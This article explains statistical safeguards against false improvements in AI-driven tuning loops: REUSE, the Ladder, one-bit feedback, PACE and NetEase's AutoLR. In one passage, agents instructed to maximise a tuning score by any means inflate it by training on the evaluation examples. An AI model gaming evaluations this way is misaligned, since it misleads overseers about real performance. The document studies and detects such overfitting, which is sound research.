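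With eight candidates, each first-round comparison gets an error rate of $0.05\times\frac12\times\frac12/8$, or about 0.0016. Half of this goes to the sign test and half to a lower limit on the size of the improvement, so the sign test has a threshold of about 0.0008. That is 25 times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/1,600. If a candidate and the current system disagree on 100 examples, the candidate must win 67 of them under REUSE and 71 under Bonferroni.

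This advantage soon disappears. If REUSE accepts a change in the first round, the sign test's threshold in the second is 0.000011, which is stricter than Bonferroni's. If it accepts nothing, its threshold becomes stricter than Bonferroni's in round seven. Some tightening is unavoidable, because even decisions to accept or reject reveal information about the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues prove this for a class of rules that accept a candidate when its lead exceeds a threshold. If the threshold rises too slowly, a proposer that sees only the decisions can collect tweaks that scored well by chance and combine them, much as in the invented example. Their construction uses graded scores, so it doesn't prove the same for tests with only right and wrong answers.

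### Results on forest data

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on Covertype, a data set of forest plots described by measurements such as elevation and soil type. The classifier had to tell one type of forest cover from the other six. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, proposed changes to the classifier, each altering at most two things, such as the learning rate or the choice of variables. The researchers trained every candidate on the same 50,000 examples. They used 20,000 other examples for tuning, 2,000 or 10,000 for the evaluation set, and 50,000 untouched examples to measure the true improvement.

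They compared REUSE with seven other rules, running each for 200 rounds, 30 times at each size. The table shows three of the rivals. Gains are improvements in accuracy over the starting classifier, in percentage points:

| Rule for accepting a change | Evaluation examples | Average gain | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best candidate if it beats the current system | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
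| Test each candidate at 0.05 | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Test each candidate at 0.05/1,600 | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Take the best candidate if it beats the current system | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Test each candidate at 0.05 | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Test each candidate at 0.05/1,600 | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

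With 2,000 examples, 19% of the promotions made by taking the best candidate were false. The final classifier was still as good as the one from REUSE, because real improvements were large and common enough to outweigh the mistakes. However, the reported score overstated the final gain by 0.43 points. Taking the best candidate, the simplest rule, would have been enough for someone who only wanted a good classifier, but not for someone who had to vouch for each change.

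The Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, even though it doesn't protect against adaptive dependence and its proposer saw the evaluation scores. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that adaptive dependence causes much harm in ordinary use, though it does show how much a correction for 1,600 tests can reduce power.

### Why the Bonferroni rule fell behind

Most improvements in this loop were small. The simplest rule gained about half a point per promotion. If a candidate and the current classifier disagree on 5% of 2,000 examples, there are 100 disagreements, and the candidate must win 71 of them, a lead of 2.1 points, to pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/1,600. Improvements of half a point or a point will nearly always fail this test. In 10 of the 30 runs, the Bonferroni rule accepted nothing in 200 rounds.

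With 10,000 examples and the same 5% disagreement, a lead of 0.9 points is enough for promotion. The loop can then accept a series of moderate improvements, and it averaged 6.5 promotions per run, each adding just over a point on average. Using five times as many examples cut the detectable gap by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five, and raised the average gain from 2.35 points to 6.90.

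The tuning subset explains why REUSE did so well with only 2,000 examples. The thresholds in the formula don't, since they soon become stricter than Bonferroni's. In these experiments, REUSE first improved a draft on the 20,000 tuning examples, then submitted it to the evaluation set only if it beat the current system on those tuning examples by at least 1.645 standard errors. In a later set of ten runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A draft can collect several small changes before REUSE submits it, and REUSE gained an average of 2.2 points per promotion.

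Choosing one draft on the tuning examples also means that $K=1$ in the formula, and that $t$ counts only the tests on the evaluation set. The thresholds for the sign test are then much more lenient:

| Test on the evaluation set | Eight candidates per test | One draft per test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00078 | 0.0063 |
| Second, after one promotion | 0.000011 | 0.00069 |
| Third, after two promotions | 0.0000003 | 0.00017 |
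| Fourth, after three promotions | 0.00000002 | 0.000063 |

All four thresholds in the last column are more lenient than Bonferroni's 0.000031. Sun and colleagues also ran a variant that picked the best candidate on the tuning examples in every round and always tested it on the evaluation set. It made no false promotions, but it made only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni rule. The tuning subset gave the tests their power, while counting histories kept them valid.

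The tests on the evaluation set still prevented false promotions. In another experiment, the researchers cut the tuning subset to 500 examples and submitted any draft that scored even slightly better on it. REUSE rejected all nine useless drafts and made 47 promotions, none false. A version that accepted every submitted draft without a test made six false promotions in ten runs, although its final classifiers were about as good.

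### What one data set can show

Sun and colleagues did not include the most obvious alternative, which is to tune on the 20,000 examples for all 200 rounds and then test once on the evaluation set. A single test on 2,000 examples would almost certainly detect a gain as large as 7 points. REUSE is worth its extra complexity when someone needs valid decisions during the run, for example because each accepted version goes into use.

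A few unusually large gains also raised REUSE's average to 7.02 points. Four of its 30 runs gained between 9.67 and 10.80 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44. Without those four, REUSE would have averaged 6.5. In ten new runs with the same settings, it averaged 6.4, which is still far above the Bonferroni rule's 2.35 but perhaps somewhat below the simplest rule's 7.04.

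Covertype suits the method because labelled examples are abundant and classifiers train quickly. Many AI agents are tested on only a few dozen tasks. On a benchmark of 60 tasks with one draft per test, a new version would have to win at least 8 tasks and lose none to earn the first promotion. The second promotion would take at least 11 wins without a loss, and the third at least 13. Few changes to an agent achieve gains that large, which are 13, 18 and 22 percentage points. The guarantee would still hold, but the loop would rarely accept a new version. Sun and colleagues suggest trying the method next on coding agents and the further training of language models.

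REUSE also computes a conservative lower limit on the total improvement. With 2,000 examples, comparing the final classifier directly with the starting one gave an average lower limit of 3.1 points, while the true gain was 7.0. With 10,000 examples, the limit was 5.3 and the true gain was 7.2. The limit was below the true gain in all 60 runs.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The idea of hiding most evaluation results from the person or program doing the tuning dates from 2015, when Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout, which adds noise to its answers. Adding noise is a technique from privacy research. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show in *Guilt-Free Interactive Data Analysis* that a method for answering questions about a data set without exposing any individual record can also protect a holdout set from overfitting. If an answer hardly depends on any single example,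 a researcher can't use it to tune to that example.

How much this helps depends on the number of queries, where a query might be a request for one model's accuracy. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries that $n$ examples can support grows exponentially with $n$ if the researcher chooses them all in advance. It grows only linearly if each query may depend on earlier answers and the data has no protection. The reusable holdout supports roughly $n^2$ adaptive queries, and Hardt and Ullman showed in 2014 that supporting more than this is computationally hard.

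The Ladder avoids that limit because it has a narrower purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced it for machine-learning competitions, whose organisers had tried to prevent overfitting by rounding scores and limiting how often teams could submit. The Ladder publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. Otherwise, the team learns only that its submission fell short. The leaderboard therefore has to be accurate only about each team's best submission, not every model the team has tried. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate under adaptive tuning, and the method also worked well on submission files from a real Kaggle competition.

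REUSE reveals even less than the Ladder because it publishes no scores. It also tests whether each accepted change is an improvement, while the Ladder aims to report the best score accurately.

### Agents that received one bit of feedback

A proposer that receives only accept or reject might search less well than one that receives full scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus worked on eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and training a small language model. In some runs the software returned each submitted model's score on the tuning subset, and in others it returned one bit indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best.

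Agents that got one bit did as well as the others, or slightly better, on unseen data in all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that most of the useful signal is coarse, because an agent chooses among quite different strategies and the better one usually wins by a visible margin. The result may not carry over to small tuning subsets, since the ones tested had at least 5,000 examples, enough for the one bit to be usually right.

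The feedback was also short enough to allow a worst-case bound on the error in the scores. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, 14 million possible histories could lead to the seventh improvement. For a score on 5,000 examples, the bound is 2.4 points either way for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. It only roughly doubles, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of histories. A calculation designed for right-or-wrong answers gave intervals of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the actual gap between scores on tuning data and unseen data was never more than 1.9 points.

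Agents with full scores did not overfit noticeably either, so restricting the feedback prevented no observable harm in these runs, though it also had no drawback. Its benefit was the guarantee, which covers only the accuracy of the scores. Unlike REUSE, the one-bit method accepts any model with a higher score, so a particular step may still be a false win.

To provoke overfitting, the researchers gave agents direct access to the tuning examples and told them to maximise the score on those examples by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the tuning subset, from 5,000 images to 200 in one case, or deliberately mislabelled some examples. They then checked 102 checkpoints, each marking a new best score. At 38 of them, the tuning score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the score on unseen data.

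The agents had done this mainly by training on the tuning examples, so the inflation came from memorising answers as well as from choosing among settings. An agent with file access can train on any examples it can read, and telling it not to is a weak safeguard. In the main experiments, the agents' workspace did not contain the tuning examples, and the evaluation software returned only the permitted feedback.

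Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem. A good strategy can usually be described in a text too short to hold a memorised set of answers, so they had a language model describe each strategy in at most 128 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from that description and the training data, without access to the tuning examples. The agent's result fell more than 5% short of the original, in relative terms, at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64.

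### When a false win becomes the new baseline

A false win in an ordinary comparison produces one wrong claim, but in an improvement loop it also changes the system that later candidates build on and must beat.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often agents that rewrite their own prompts accept edits that don't help. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, and the loop kept any edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. In one experiment, where the agents' answers varied randomly between attempts and no large improvement was available, the loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of these edits brought no gain on 120 other problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy over the run, while the largest ended where it had started.

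PACE replaces the rule with a betting test. For each new candidate, the test starts with one unit of money and goes through the problems one at a time. It skips problems that the candidate and the current prompt both get right or both get wrong. On every other problem, it bets half its money on the candidate, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The loop accepts the candidate once the money reaches 20 units.

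If the candidate is no better than the current prompt, each bet is fair at best, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that money in such a game ever grows twentyfold is at most 1/20. The loop can therefore check after every problem and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without exceeding a 5% error rate for that candidate. In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted in the prompt a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. PACE accepted only that edit in each run and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

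The test needs at least eight wins without a loss to reach 20. On 40 problems that is a lead of 20 points, so PACE can easily miss smaller gains. When ZayxShawn planted a weaker instruction whose removal would add about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them on average. The simple rule gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so in a run with 100 useless candidates, PACE could accept up to five on average. The proof also doesn't cover candidates shaped by earlier results on the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats reuse as a question for experiment. In the Covertype experiment, a simpler test at the same 0.05 level made four false promotions among 193 with 2,000 examples and three among 243 with 10,000. Few candidates in that experiment were useless, so it is weak evidence about loops in which most are.

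*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the same danger in a commercial system at the Chinese company NetEase, where AI agents propose, program and test changes to the software that recommends posts and videos in a gaming app. The logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations from several months. If a change raises a combined score by a set amount and doesn't harm certain protected measures, the system rewrites its working code, and all later changes start from the new version. The researchers call the risk a "KEEP ratchet", after the label for accepted changes. Every accepted change is recorded as progress, even if the improvement wasn't real, and nothing in the loop undoes a mistake.

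The system accepted roughly 70 of the 1,586 changes, each based on a single run. The researchers used a required gain of 0.001 in their analysis because the logs often did not record the actual threshold. The middle half of all measured changes spanned about 0.0012, so the required gain was no larger than the ordinary spread of results. The software could have raised the threshold to match the noise between repeated runs, but that feature was switched off.

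Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how many of the 70 were false, because that would have required repeating the runs. Engineers tested some of the resulting versions live with users, and nine reviews of those tests reported gains. But the engineers chose which versions to test, and the surviving records don't link each launch to the changes behind it. The researchers recommend repeating a promising result before adding the change to the baseline, and storing the change separately until then. This takes extra training runs, but only for the changes that pass the first check, about one in twenty.
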